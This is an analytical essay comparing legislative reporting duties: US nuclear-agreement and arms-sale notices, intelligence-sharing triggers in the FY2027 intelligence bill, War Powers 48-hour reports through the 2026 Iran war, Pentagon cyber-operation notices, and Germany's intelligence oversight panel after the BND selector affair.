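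Hibbs also predicted that the papers would hold "zero interest" for anyone looking for sensitive technology transfers. If he was right, officials spent months withholding papers that would have caused them little embarrassment. He suggested habit as one reason. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for weapons and nonproliferation, may have assumed that "their" committees were the Armed Services committees and that they owed the others less. A drafter could prevent that mistake by naming the recipients, as section 123e does. A reporting trigger would also have been easy to write here, since every authorisation is signed and dated.

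### Arms sales below the threshold

The weapons that Saudi Arabia bought in the same years fell under thresholds, the best known being $14 million for major defence equipment. (Congress uses another numerical trigger for its own weapons programmes, when their costs grow by more than a set percentage.)

The notices under these thresholds did not always satisfy the committees. Congressional sources complained to Hibbs that the executive branch had refused to give them some information about arms sales notices because it was proprietary. The law also lets a president skip the review period in an emergency. In May 2019 the administration declared an emergency to move ahead with sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, so Congress learned of the sales but had no review period in which to object.

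Sales below the thresholds needed no advance certification. In August 2020 the State Department's inspector general reportedly counted 4,221 such transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since January 2017, worth about $11.2 billion in total. Officials or companies may have split large orders into smaller ones to avoid certifying them to Congress.

The count does not prove that orders were split. If the figures are right, the average transfer was worth about $2.7 million, well below $14 million. A large customer with American aircraft and missiles would place thousands of small orders for parts and ammunition anyway. To prove splitting, an investigator would need to find several transfers that made up one order. Even so, the figures suggest a large gap in coverage, because small sales can add up to a policy that Congress would want to debate. Some of these sales may have appeared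 in the quarterly arms-export reports, but only after they were made.

Nuclear talks and arms sales are only loosely comparable. Talks may continue for years without the price and date that a sale has, so Congress could not simply have applied a dollar threshold to Perry's conversations. Officials may also guard a negotiating position more closely than a contract. The two designs differ most clearly in what an outsider could find out afterwards. The inspector general could count the transactions that fell outside the thresholds, and Congress could then debate changing them. GAO could not establish whether the standing duty had failed to bring out information, or how much.

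### From the audit to the 2026 agreement

GAO suggested that Congress amend the Atomic Energy Act to require briefings at regular intervals, for instance every quarter, and to specify what they should cover, such as difficulties in getting a partner to accept nonproliferation conditions. Listing those difficulties would require officials to report unwelcome facts. Fixed dates would also remove the argument over whether talks have begun, since officials would have to give the briefing either way.

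GAO also recommended that the State Department commit to regular, substantive briefings, and the department agreed. In July 2021, officials told GAO that they now contacted committee staff every quarter to offer briefings, which took place several months apart and were more substantive than before. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, but it relied on the officials' account, and a department can abandon its own practice more easily than a statutory duty.

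Congress had meanwhile added a trigger in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, which requires a special report if the president wants an agreement with a country that has not adopted an Additional Protocol. The report must reach Congress 90 days before the president submits the formal assessment of how the agreement meets nonproliferation requirements. *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* (Davenport, 2026) describes the report that the second Trump administration sent in about the last week of November 2025, shortly after Trump and the Saudi crown prince announced a framework for nuclear cooperation.

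The report disclosed that Saudi Arabia would not have to adopt an Additional Protocol. Instead, a bilateral safeguards agreement would apply only to facilities involved in sensitive US-Saudi cooperation. The report listed enrichment among the areas of potential cooperation, though it did not state outright that Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium. Days earlier, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had both said that any agreement must meet the gold standard.

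This comparison is better than the one with arms sales because the country, the subject and the president were the same. Committee staff had learned about formal talks from the press when only the standing duty applied. Under the trigger, the administration told Congress in writing about two of the agreement's most contentious terms roughly eight months before the two governments signed it. The most likely reason for the difference is the 90-day wait, which worked like the waiting periods in earlier atomic energy law.

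Still, the talks were stuck in 2018, whereas by November 2025 the White House had publicly announced the framework and wanted credit for it. The report also described the terms as favorably as possible and didn't state the most important one, which members had to infer. Its text became public only because someone gave a copy to Davenport's magazine, *Arms Control Today*.

The two governments signed the agreement in July 2026. Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, reports that Trump's announcement of it surprised members of Congress, although the standing duty in section 123e still applied. It is unclear how much the two committees had heard privately. They already had the November report, so the timing may have surprised them more than the terms.

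The Trump administration sent its civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress on 24 August. *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (Lee, Kim and Madhani 2026) reports that the administration classified the entire document. This was unusual, because administrations had published earlier agreements of this kind, known as 123 agreements, and kept only some annexes secret. Classifying the whole agreement satisfies the duty to submit it, but makes it hard for members to consult outside experts or explain their objections to voters.

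The terms later became public. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, describes a 30-year agreement with a possible path to enrichment inside Saudi Arabia, depending on a two-year joint study of whether enrichment would be commercially viable. The analysis also notes that, the day after the signing, Trump announced a condition that is not in the text, saying the agreement would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joined the Abraham Accords and normalised relations with Israel. A duty to submit an agreement gives Congress only the document, so it can miss conditions that a president attaches separately. Section 123e might cover such a condition because it extends to any initiative relating to an agreement.

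In September, House Democrats introduced a resolution to block the agreement (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey followed on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2026, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*). On 1 December the two senators said they expected a Senate vote within days, but Zengerle judged the resolution unlikely to pass both chambers. AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later in December, though the Democratic majorities taking over Congress in January could make it hard to carry out.

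### Weapons and intelligence for Israel

The second comparison comes from the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, published in August 2026. Five Republicans attached their own statement to it: the chairman, Tom Cotton, and Senators James Risch, Susan Collins, Michael Rounds and Ted Budd. They complain about what Congress heard during Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. They write that the secretary of defense notified Congress of pauses in weapons shipments to Israel, but that Avril Haines, President Biden's Director of National Intelligence, did not notify Congress of "any adjustments to intelligence support".

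The senators blame the law as well as Haines. When Congress created the director's job in 2004, it gave the director broad authority over intelligence sharing with foreign services and expected him or her to be open with the committees about it. Congress did not think it needed the notification requirements that bind the secretaries of defense and state on military assistance.

The standing duty to keep the committees informed of "all intelligence activities" was in force throughout, yet the five senators don't accuse Haines of breaking it. They may have doubted that reducing support for a partner counts as an intelligence activity, or that the adjustments were significant enough to report. Either doubt would show that a standing duty does little to help a committee prove an omission, even when its chairman makes the complaint.

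This is one side's account, by Republicans about a Democratic administration. It doesn't describe the adjustments or how long they lasted, and it includes no reply from Haines. Three Democrats on the committee wrote separate views that neither supported nor disputed the claim. Haines could have argued that intelligence services adjust what they share with partners all the time, and that committees would be overwhelmed with notices if every change had to be reported. That argument is reasonable for small changes but would be weak if officials had cut off a major source of intelligence during a war.

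The law may be less of a reason for the weapons notices than the senators suggest. Shipments are hard to stop quietly, because the manufacturer, the military and the buyer all notice. The Biden administration held back a shipment of heavy bombs in May 2024, and the news soon became public. An official who expects the press to report a pause has good reason to tell Congress first. When intelligence sharing is reduced, the partner may notice, but fewer people know and most of them cannot talk about it. The episode is consistent with duties to report listed events working better than a standing duty, but it would probably have looked much the same if neither law had existed.

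Elsewhere in the same report, the Senate Intelligence Committee thanks the agencies for keeping it "fully and currently informed" about Russian and Chinese nuclear developments. The agencies evidently met the standing duty to the committee's satisfaction on this subject, where they had no reason to hide what other countries were doing.

### The Ukraine pause and the new deadlines

The Trump administration's pause in intelligence for Ukraine went differently, although the same standing duty applied. In early March 2025, days after Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled on camera at the White House, the administration suspended military aid and intelligence support. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed the intelligence pause in a television interview on 5 March. The administration lifted both suspensions on 11 March after talks with Ukrainian officials in Saudi Arabia.

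If the five senators are right about Israel, one administration kept quiet about a change in intelligence support and the next discussed one on television within days. The wording of the duty cannot explain this difference. Trump was using the pause to pressure Ukraine, so his officials had little reason to conceal it. But discussing it on television does not amount to notifying the committees, and members cannot learn from an interview which intelligence had stopped or what harm that might do.

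The committee approved S. 4615 by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would replace some of this discretion with the following triggers:

| Section | Event | Deadline | Who must notify the intelligence committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | A decision to pause, end, restrict or materially downgrade intelligence support for Ukraine | 15 days | Director of National Intelligence |
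| 620 | Giving Ukraine early warning of a possible Russian attack after an armistice or settlement | 5 days | Director of National Intelligence |
| 620 | Resuming support after a Russian attack that breaks an armistice or settlement | 5 days | Director of National Intelligence |
| 621 | A decision to pause, end, restrict or materially downgrade support for Israel, Ukraine, Taiwan or another country the president designates | 48 hours | Director of National Intelligence |
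| 622 | A decision to materially increase, suspend, reduce or otherwise alter intelligence sharing with Israel | 15 days | President |

A director who cut support for Ukraine would owe one notice within 48 hours and another within 15 days. The shorter deadline is much more useful. The pause of March 2025 lasted about a week, so under a 15-day rule the notice could lawfully have arrived after intelligence sharing had resumed. Under the 48-hour rule, members would have heard while they could still object. If the bill's final version kept only the 15-day deadlines, it would not guarantee notice during a pause as short as that one, which is the only recent case whose dates are public.

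The longer notices have their own advantages. Section 620 requires the director to explain the reason for a cut, how long it should last and how it would affect Ukraine's military operations. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, so people outside the committee could read part of it. Section 622 is the only one that covers increases. That would matter to members such as Michael Bennet, a Democrat, who wrote in the committee's report that Israeli intelligence had been too optimistic about how a war with Iran would go. Members who worry that the United States relies too heavily on a partner would want to know about increases as well as cuts.

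The bill also limits when officials may make a cut. Under section 620, the director must first identify a "specific and identifiable national security concern", such as evidence that Russia has compromised part of the Ukrainian government. Section 622 sets a similar test for Israel and requires the president to document the reasons. Officials who must write down a reason before acting will find it harder to claim later that there was nothing to report.

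Section 621 applies to "intelligence support or intelligence activities", so officials could no longer argue that support for a partner falls outside the duty. They would still decide whether a downgrade was "material", much as agencies now decide what is "significant". Every notice about a cut also depends on someone making a "decision". If officers gradually passed on less without an order from above, the director might say that no decision had started the notice period.

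Coverage of countries is narrower still. The list names Israel, Ukraine and Taiwan, and only the president, who would also be the one cutting off the intelligence, can add others. A sudden end to sharing with Poland or Japan would trigger no notice under these sections, and the committees would again have to rely on the standing duty. Like the list Casey signed after the harbour mining, this one largely reflects the disputes its drafters remember. Each party had its own reason to vote for it. The five Republicans wrote about Israel under Biden and did not mention the Ukraine pause under Trump, while Bennet's statement put the most weight on uninterrupted support for Ukraine.

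The bill would add triggers on other subjects, including some on the agencies' use of AI. Another would require intelligence officials to notify the committees immediately when they use certain powers to declassify information, and to enclose a copy. The Senate Intelligence Committee explained that it had "historically not received timely notice" of such decisions. The standing duty had been law for more than four decades by then, and the committee responded by proposing another listed event.

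## Reports within 48 hours on military force and cyber operations

The deadlines in the 2027 intelligence bill are still proposals, but presidents have worked under a 48-hour deadline since 1973. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress after sending armed forces into combat or certain other situations. Most of these reports are public, which makes this the best-documented duty in US law to report a listed event. Presidents have usually sent the reports, but one kind starts a countdown to the end of the operation, and presidents have avoided wording that would identify a report as that kind.

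### Three triggers and one clock

Congress passed the Resolution over President Nixon's veto, after a war in Vietnam that included a bombing campaign in Cambodia hidden even from Congress. Section 4(a) applies when Congress has not declared war. The president must report in writing within 48 hours of sending forces:

1. into hostilities, or into a situation where the circumstances clearly indicate that hostilities are imminent
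2. into a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters while equipped for combat, unless the deployment is only for supply, replacement, repair or training
3. in numbers that substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already in a foreign country

Each report must give the circumstances, the legal authority, and the estimated scope and duration of the operation. Only the first trigger also limits how long the president can use the forces. Under section 5(b), the president must stop using them within 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation or extends the period. The president can add up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

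The 60 days run from the day the report arrives or the day it is due, whichever comes first, because the drafters foresaw that a president might not send it. On paper, a president therefore cannot delay the start by withholding the report or leaving out the section number.

Somebody has to decide whether forces have entered "hostilities", a word the Resolution doesn't define. In 1973 the House Foreign Affairs Committee said it included "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" but where there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. Two years later the State Department's legal adviser told Congress it meant a situation in which American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile units. Courts could choose between these readings, but they have long avoided such disputes, especially when members of Congress bring the case (Defense One, 2026).

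### The missing section number

Researchers at New York University keep a database of the unclassified 48-hour reports. Their *Methodology* counts more than 120 as of 24 July 2025, excluding the updates presidents must send every six months on continuing operations. In *War Powers Resolution Reporting* (2020), Bridgeman analysed the 105 filed by the end of 2019. Only one cited section 4(a)(1), which covers hostilities and starts the clock. President Ford sent it on 15 May 1975, about the rescue of the *Mayaguez*, a merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized. The fighting was already over, so the clock did not constrain Ford.

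Later presidents have rarely named any section, so the researchers had to infer the trigger from the text of each report. They used the executive branch's own narrow definition of hostilities where they could, and still classed 38 of the 105 reports as hostilities reports. The clock had therefore started in 37 cases in which the president did not name the provision that starts it.

The waiting periods in atomic energy law gave officials a reason to send a notice. The 60-day clock gives officials who want an operation to continue a reason to keep the notice vague, because notice of hostilities makes the operation unlawful after 60 days unless Congress acts. They have less reason to send nothing, because combat is hard to hide and a missing report would be an obvious violation. A prompt letter that doesn't say which trigger applies avoids both the 60-day limit and an obvious violation.

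Presidents have also disputed how long hostilities lasted. During the Iran-Iraq war, President Reagan sent the Navy to protect oil tankers in the Persian Gulf, and he reported six clashes with Iran between September 1987 and July 1988. In each of the last three reports, he added words such as "we regard this incident as closed". By treating each clash as a separate event, he could fight for about ten months without reaching the 60-day limit. According to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026), the United States later took the opposite position before the International Court of Justice, asking the judges to consider a "recurring pattern of attacks" by Iran.

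President Obama used another argument over Libya in 2011. He had reported American airstrikes as hostilities, but at the 60-day mark his administration said they no longer counted as hostilities. It argued that the United States was only supporting NATO, few Americans were in danger, the risk of escalation was small and the strikes were limited. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee both disagreed.

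Congress can itself declare that the hostilities trigger applies when a president's report does not say so. According to Fortune (2026), Reagan did not cite the Resolution when he told Congress in 1982 that he was sending troops to Lebanon as peacekeepers. The next year, after some of those troops had died, Congress passed a law declaring that the trigger had applied since 29 August 1983. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2015) identifies this as the only time Congress had done so. The law needed Reagan's signature, which he gave as part of a compromise that authorised the troops to stay.

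The clock may still restrain presidents somewhat. Scott Anderson (2026) argues in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that presidents adjust the pace and scope of operations to appear to comply, partly because a flagrant breach might lead a court to intervene and partly because they need Congress to fund a long war. Bridgeman also found that presidents had congressional authorisation when they began each major war from 1975 to 2019. The data cannot show that the clock was the reason, and the pattern ended in 2026.

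### Drug boats, Venezuela and Iran

On 2 September 2025 the US military began bombing boats in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. The administration sent Congress a 48-hour report that month. Just Security points out that only the hostilities trigger could have required the report, because the strikes put no combat-equipped forces into a foreign country. In November, after about 60 days of strikes, an unnamed senior official told the Washington Post that they did "not rise to the level of 'hostilities'", because drones largely carried them out and the crews on the boats could not endanger Americans. But the first strike, after which the administration had sent its report, was of the same kind.

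This argument would exempt almost any attack on people who cannot shoot back. It also came too late to affect the first report, in which the administration had already told Congress about the strikes. The clock did not stop the administration from reporting the strikes, but it gave officials a reason to redefine them afterward.

President Trump also filed a report after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to the National Constitution Center. The capture was already world news, and the raid was too short to test the 60-day limit on unauthorized hostilities. Of the 38 hostilities reports filed up to 2019, 17 also concerned actions lasting a day or two. Trump's report on the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 was similar. He sent it on 23 June, two days after the strikes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

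The war on Iran lasted much longer. It began on 28 February 2026 with joint American and Israeli strikes, and Trump reported it by letter on 2 March. ABC News (2026) quotes him describing the letter as part of his "efforts to keep Congress fully informed", consistent with the Resolution. He used the language of a standing duty and did not name the hostilities trigger. Manes notes in *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress* (2026) that he also did not explain why he had attacked without authorisation from Congress.

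The 60 days ended on 1 May. Trump had ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, and he now wrote to Congress that there had been "no exchange of fire" since then and that hostilities "have terminated". To say that hostilities had ended, he had to acknowledge that they had begun on 28 February. Presidents usually avoid that admission, but this time it helped him argue that he had met the deadline.

The letter left out much of what had happened. The Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and on 19 April a destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, which Marines then seized. On 4 May US forces shot down Iranian drones and missiles and destroyed six speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The next day the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. In June the Office of Senator Kelly argued in a letter to the Office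 of Legal Counsel (*Letter to OLC*, 2026) that both the blockade and the continued use of lethal force were hostilities.

If these clashes were part of the war that began in February, the time limit had expired. If they were separate, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested of the operation in the strait, each would normally need its own report. Earlier presidents who treated clashes as separate had filed a report for each one. Anderson wrote that, as of 8 May, the Trump administration had not publicly done so.

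Congress had in fact given it a way to report without starting a clock. A 2023 amendment requires a report after any incident in which US forces take part in an attack or hostilities, even in self-defence, if Congress has not authorised the action and section 4 does not already cover it. But a report on the 19 April incident would have contradicted Trump's claim that nobody had exchanged fire. The consequence attached to one notice can therefore discourage officials from sending another that has no consequence of its own. (The administration may have sent classified reports, which would not show up in the public record.)

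Others in Washington did not accept that the war had ended. In June government inspectors general began a legally required review, treating the conflict as having lasted more than 60 days (Gardenswartz and Bull, *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*, 2026). They did not need the president to agree that hostilities were continuing. On 23 June the Senate joined the House in directing Trump to end the war, the first time both chambers had done this since 1973 (Zengerle, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026). The resolution did not go to the president for signature and probably did not bind him. The Senate rejected a binding version the next day.

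Trump did report again after American strikes on 7 July, but he dated the letter 10 July, apparently about a day after the 48-hour deadline. According to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026), he called the strikes "defensive" and "limited" but wrote that forces were ready for further action. On 10 July he also declared on social media that the ceasefire was over. The two sides had already traded fire on and off for months, so the timing of the report was tied more closely to the change in his public position than to the fighting. The report also opened a new 60-day window, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026).

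The wording of these letters can affect what Congress does next. In May a House Democrat told Axios that Republican leaders might refuse to hold votes on ending the war because, officially, there were no hostilities to end (*Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers*, 2026). The House still voted again on 23 July, when four Republicans joined the Democrats.

### Notices without a clock

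Congress has since created several duties to report within 48 hours that do not limit the operation itself. Three, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, apply to the Defense Department. These reports go to the defence committees (the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers), as do the advance notices of special access programmes.

| Section | Event that requires notice within 48 hours |
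|---|---|
| 130f | A sensitive military operation |
| 395 | A sensitive military cyber operation |
| 396 | Use as a weapon of a cyber capability that a military department has approved for such use under international law |

A "sensitive military operation" now means any of the following:

- a lethal or capture operation against a specific individual or individuals, by US forces or by a foreign partner working with them
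- an operation by US forces in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners
- an operation by US forces to free someone from hostile foreign forces

The legislative history in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* shows that Congress changed this definition repeatedly. The original 2013 duty covered only lethal and capture operations outside "a theater of major hostilities". In 2016, when it set the 48-hour limit, Congress added operations in self-defence but still left out any "declared theater of active armed conflict". In 2018 it replaced that phrase with a list of three excluded countries, Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq. The list was clearer, but for more than three years the section did not apply in places where American troops were fighting. The January 2020 strike that killed the Iranian commander Qassem Soleimani, for example, took place in Iraq. Congress removed the exclusion in December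 2021 and added hostage rescues.

That last rewrite also left an outdated cross-reference. Since 2018 the secretary of defense has had to notify the committees within 48 hours of making a foreign force eligible for American protection under the self-defence category. The 2021 amendment renumbered that category, but as of August 2025 the notification provision still cited the old number. A court would probably read the provision as Congress intended, but Congress has to maintain a list of reportable events and can accidentally weaken it.

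The risks that the department rates under section 395 include political retaliation and unintended detection, and the secretary may also report a cyber operation that falls below the required rating. The section covers operations against terrorist organisations or countries with which the United States is not in "hostilities", as the War Powers Resolution uses the word, or is in hostilities that it has not publicly acknowledged. It therefore did not require notice of cyberattacks on Iran during the open war in March 2026, but did once Trump said that hostilities had ended. Officials who read "hostilities" narrowly to avoid the Resolution's 60-day clock must give more cyber notices, which gives them some reason to use the word consistently.

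Section 396 fills part of the gap left by the risk ratings, because it requires notice of any use of an approved cyber weapon, whatever the risk. Its wording doesn't cover unapproved weapons, though the committees would probably most want to know if a unit used one without the required legal review. Sections 395 and 396 also exclude covert actions, which the president reports through findings.

These notices have fewer consequences for officials than a hostilities report does, so one would expect officials to send them more readily and write them more frankly. Nobody outside the government and the committees can check this, because the notices are classified and the public doesn't know how many the department has sent, how many operations should have produced one, or how much information they contain. The department may well have sent section 130f notices about the 2026 clashes with Iran,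 since it described its operation in the strait as defensive. If so, members of the defence committees learned of each clash within two days, while the president was telling Congress that none had happened.

The law also specifies little of what the reports must contain. Sections 130f and 395 both require "notice in writing", and the secretary writes the procedures for complying, although the committees must see them. If news of a covered operation leaks, the secretary must notify the committees immediately. This is a useful safeguard, since the committees should not have to rely on the press for long.

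### What the reports reveal

The War Powers reports are a better guide to what such notices contain because outsiders can read them. Bridgeman found that presidents almost always explained the purpose of an operation, usually in general terms, and stated their legal authority in all but two of the 105 reports. They were much worse at saying how long the operation would last. In 68 reports they wrote, in effect, that it would end when the mission did, and in eight they gave no estimate. They gave a specific duration in only 29, and in 24 of those cases the operation was over before the 48 hours were up. The other five were the only specific forecasts of a longer operation in four and a half decades.

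Some of this vagueness reflects real uncertainty, because few people can predict the course of a war on its second day. But the Defense Department generally estimates how large and how long an operation will be, so it should know more than it tells Congress. Officials may also withhold details because they fear that members would expect the same detail in later reports.

The record also overstates how well presidents would comply when activities are secret. Presidents reported wars, evacuations and air raids that the press was covering anyway. They reported smaller incidents less consistently. The Reagan administration reported a clash with Libya in 1986 but not the shooting down of Libyan jets in 1981 and 1989. Reporting is weaker still when American forces help others fight. Presidents filed no 48-hour report when US surveillance aircraft helped Saudi Arabia shoot down Iranian planes in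 1984, or when the military refuelled Saudi aircraft bombing Yemen. The researchers know of no 48-hour report about a cyber operation, and the executive branch has long held that the Resolution does not apply to covert operations.

A first report also goes out of date quickly. The next one is not due for six months, about four months after the 60-day clock has run out. Presidents ignored that requirement for years. The researchers found no six-month updates from before the Clinton administration, although the peacekeeping mission in Sinai that Reagan reported has continued ever since. Bridgeman recommends that Congress make presidents name the trigger for each report and report again before the 60-day clock runs out. The second change would probably achieve more, because a president who has to name the trigger can still argue about the word "hostilities", but a report due on day 30 would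 have to describe what the forces were doing by then.

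## Germany's intelligence oversight panel and its 2016 list of reportable events

For decades, Germany's parliament relied on an open-ended reporting duty to learn what the intelligence services were doing. In 2016, after a surveillance scandal, it defined part of that duty with a list of three kinds of event, and the same law gave its oversight panel a full-time investigator. The investigator seems to have contributed more to oversight than the list. The list does not clearly cover the practices behind the scandal, and one of its entries applies only to matters already under public discussion.

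### A duty without definitions

The Bundestag, the elected chamber of Germany's parliament, oversees the federal intelligence services through the Parliamentary Oversight Panel (Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium). Under the panel's rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung* (2018), the Bundestag elects each of the nine members by absolute majority. They meet in secret and act for the whole chamber. They oversee the foreign intelligence service (Bundesnachrichtendienst, BND), the domestic intelligence service and the military counterintelligence service.

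The panel grew out of a body of trusted members that Chancellor Konrad Adenauer created in 1956 without a basis in statute, according to the Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Kontrollgremien* (2025). A formal commission replaced it in 1978 and gained wider powers in 1999. A 2009 reform put the panel into the constitution and set out its rights to see files, question officials and enter the services' offices.

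The Bundestag's *Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium (PKGr)* (2025) summarises three duties in section 4 of the panel's governing statute. The federal government must inform the panel comprehensively about the services' general activity, tell it about "events of particular importance", and report on other matters when it asks. These duties fall on the government, not on the heads of the services, and section 4 sets no deadline. Until 2016 it also gave no examples of important events, whereas US intelligence law had since 1980 named specific matters that its general duty included.

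The government and panel members disagreed repeatedly about which events were important enough to report. The explanatory notes to the 2016 reform, in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur weiteren Fortentwicklung der parlamentarischen Kontrolle der Nachrichtendienste* (2016), acknowledge these disputes. They cite a 2006 assessment of events connected with the Iraq war and counterterrorism, in which the panel complained that the government should have informed it earlier and more fully in several cases. In 2014 the panel tried to settle the question itself by adding a description of "events of particular importance" to its rules of procedure.

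### The NSA's search terms and the BND's own

A selector is a search term, such as a telephone number or email address, that an agency uses to pick messages out of a large stream of communications. At Bad Aibling in Bavaria, the BND searched communications using selectors that the NSA supplied. The BND was supposed to filter out any selectors that targeted Germans or harmed German interests.

In late 2005, BND employees noticed that the NSA had sent selectors they judged harmful to German interests. In the summer of 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, the press reported that the joint surveillance affected European Union offices and Germans. The BND then checked the selectors internally and found that its first filter had stopped only some of the improper ones.

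The panel did not learn of these results at the time. The problem became public in April 2015, after a parliamentary committee of inquiry into the NSA asked for evidence. The Chancellery, which supervises the BND, said it had found out only the month before. If so, the government could not have told the panel sooner. Section 4 puts no duty on BND officers themselves, so a fact they keep from the Chancellery may never reach the panel.

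The BND had also been using its own selectors against friendly governments. In October 2013, after reports that the NSA had targeted her mobile phone, Chancellor Angela Merkel said that spying among friends was unacceptable. The BND began removing such selectors that autumn, but the government did not tell the panel about them until October 2015.

The panel first criticised this mildly. In an activity report published by the Bundestag, it found that the government had generally kept it adequately informed but should have reported earlier and more fully on the BND's own collection. It told the government to use the criteria in the panel's rules from then on. In a later review, the panel wrote that it had learned of "massive problems" late and inadequately.

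Officials may have seen nothing to report partly because they believed that no law restricted what they were doing, and so treated it as routine. A June 2015 reform paper by the parliamentary group of the Social Democrats, who were then in government, noted that the BND carefully filtered out Germans' communications but faced hardly any limits on monitoring foreigners abroad (SPD-Fraktion, 2015). A BND employee from Bad Aibling had told the inquiry that everything there was, in effect, open season.

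The selectors were also embarrassing because the government was publicly objecting to American spying on allies. The government had a duty to report comprehensively on the services' general activity, which included the selectors even if nobody thought them particularly important, so it breached that duty by not reporting them.

### Why the government withheld the NSA lists

When the committee of inquiry asked for the NSA's selector lists, the government refused. It argued that its secrecy agreements with the United States required American consent, and that disclosure would damage the BND's ability to work with foreign services.

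As a compromise, the government appointed Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge nominated by the committee, to examine the American selectors that the BND had rejected at Bad Aibling. According to the Bundestag's *Nachfragen zu den Selektorenlisten von NSA und BND*, his public report gave the number of these selectors that belonged to German or European state institutions and diplomatic missions. Members so learned something about the scale of the problem without seeing the lists.

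The Left and Green parliamentary groups, then in opposition, sued the government in the Federal Constitutional Court. In October 2016 the court ruled for the government, holding that the interest in secrecy outweighed the committee's interest in seeing the lists. A month earlier it had dismissed a similar case from the G 10 Commission, the body that approves surveillance affecting the privacy of post and telecommunications, because the commission lacked standing.

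The panel's own statute allows similar refusals. Under section 6, in the text that the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz (the justice ministry) provides, the government's duty covers only information that the services have the authority to pass on. It may also refuse to inform the panel for these reasons:

- compelling reasons to do with protecting access to intelligence
- the personal rights of third parties
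- the "core area" of the executive's own responsibility

The government must explain any such refusal to the panel.

The concern about foreign partners is reasonable. Konstantin von Notz, a Green member who then chaired the panel, said in 2024 that the tip about the "Saxon Separatists", a far-right group, had come from a foreign service. Partners might share less if they expected German politicians to read what they sent. But the selectors showed what the BND was doing for the NSA on German soil, and under this rule a foreign agency could stop German members from checking that work.

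The 2016 reform reduced this problem a little. If the services lack authority to release information, the government must now tell the panel so and, if the panel asks, take suitable steps to get permission. Members can at least learn that they are not seeing everything, as members of the US intelligence committees can under the 2010 rule on limited covert action notices.

### The three kinds of event

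The governing parties introduced the reform in July 2016, and it became law later that year. It did not replace the general duty. Section 4 now specifies that "events of particular importance" include, in translation:

1. substantial changes in the external and internal security situation
2. events within an agency that have considerable effects on how it performs its tasks
3. individual incidents that are the subject of political discussion or public reporting

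The government must report the listed events without being asked. According to the notes in the Bundestag bill, the list does not exclude other cases, so it should not have narrowed the duty to report.

The first entry mostly covers news about threats. Officials usually have little reason to hide such news, and it may help them argue for more money or powers. They would have more reason to hide a change that the services had failed to foresee.

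The second entry is the most useful for exposing unwelcome facts. It would naturally cover a spy inside the BND, a failed computer system or a serious loss of staff. It fits the selectors less well, because surveillance of friendly governments might be unlawful or politically disastrous without stopping the BND from doing its work. The BND's decision to remove those selectors would fit better, but an official could still argue that dropping some search terms had no "considerable" effect. The list does not mention illegal activity or surveillance of allies.

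The third entry applies only after at least part of a secret has come out, so it cannot expose one that is completely hidden. It can still be useful, because the government must then give the panel its own account, which members can compare with the press reports. In 2013 this entry might have required a fuller explanation of what the BND was doing for the NSA. It would have been less help with the BND's own selectors, because the public argument that autumn was about American spying and officials could have treated German spying as a separate matter.

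The panel had already listed reportable events in its rules of procedure in 2014, yet the government said nothing about the BND's selectors until October 2015. Defining reportable events did not produce a prompt report, although this is an imperfect test because rules of procedure have less force than a statute.

### The standing commissioner

The other part of the reform dealt with the panel's shortage of time and staff. Members also sit on other committees and often cannot follow an investigation closely. According to the notes to the bill, the panel could not make enough use of its rights, particularly over technical surveillance, which takes expertise to understand.

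The Bundestag created a standing commissioner, who investigates for the panel and manages its staff. The president of the Bundestag appoints the commissioner on the panel's proposal to a five-year term, renewable once. The commissioner can use the panel's rights to inspect files, question officials and visit offices, and should report on the results at every panel meeting. Some investigations take place regularly and do not require prior suspicion.

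The evidence from the selector affair favours this approach. After the government finally told the panel about the BND's own selectors, the panel investigated them itself. It published the results in *Öffentliche Bewertung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums* (July 2016), two days after the governing parties introduced their bill. According to the Bundestag paper that later reviewed the matter, the investigation had exposed considerable structural and technical defects, as well as legally questionable reasons for using sensitive search terms. The later review examined whether the BND's new quality checks ensured that its selectors were lawful. A notice in 2013 would have told the panel about the practice sooner, but it probably would not have shown that the legal reasoning behind it was weak.

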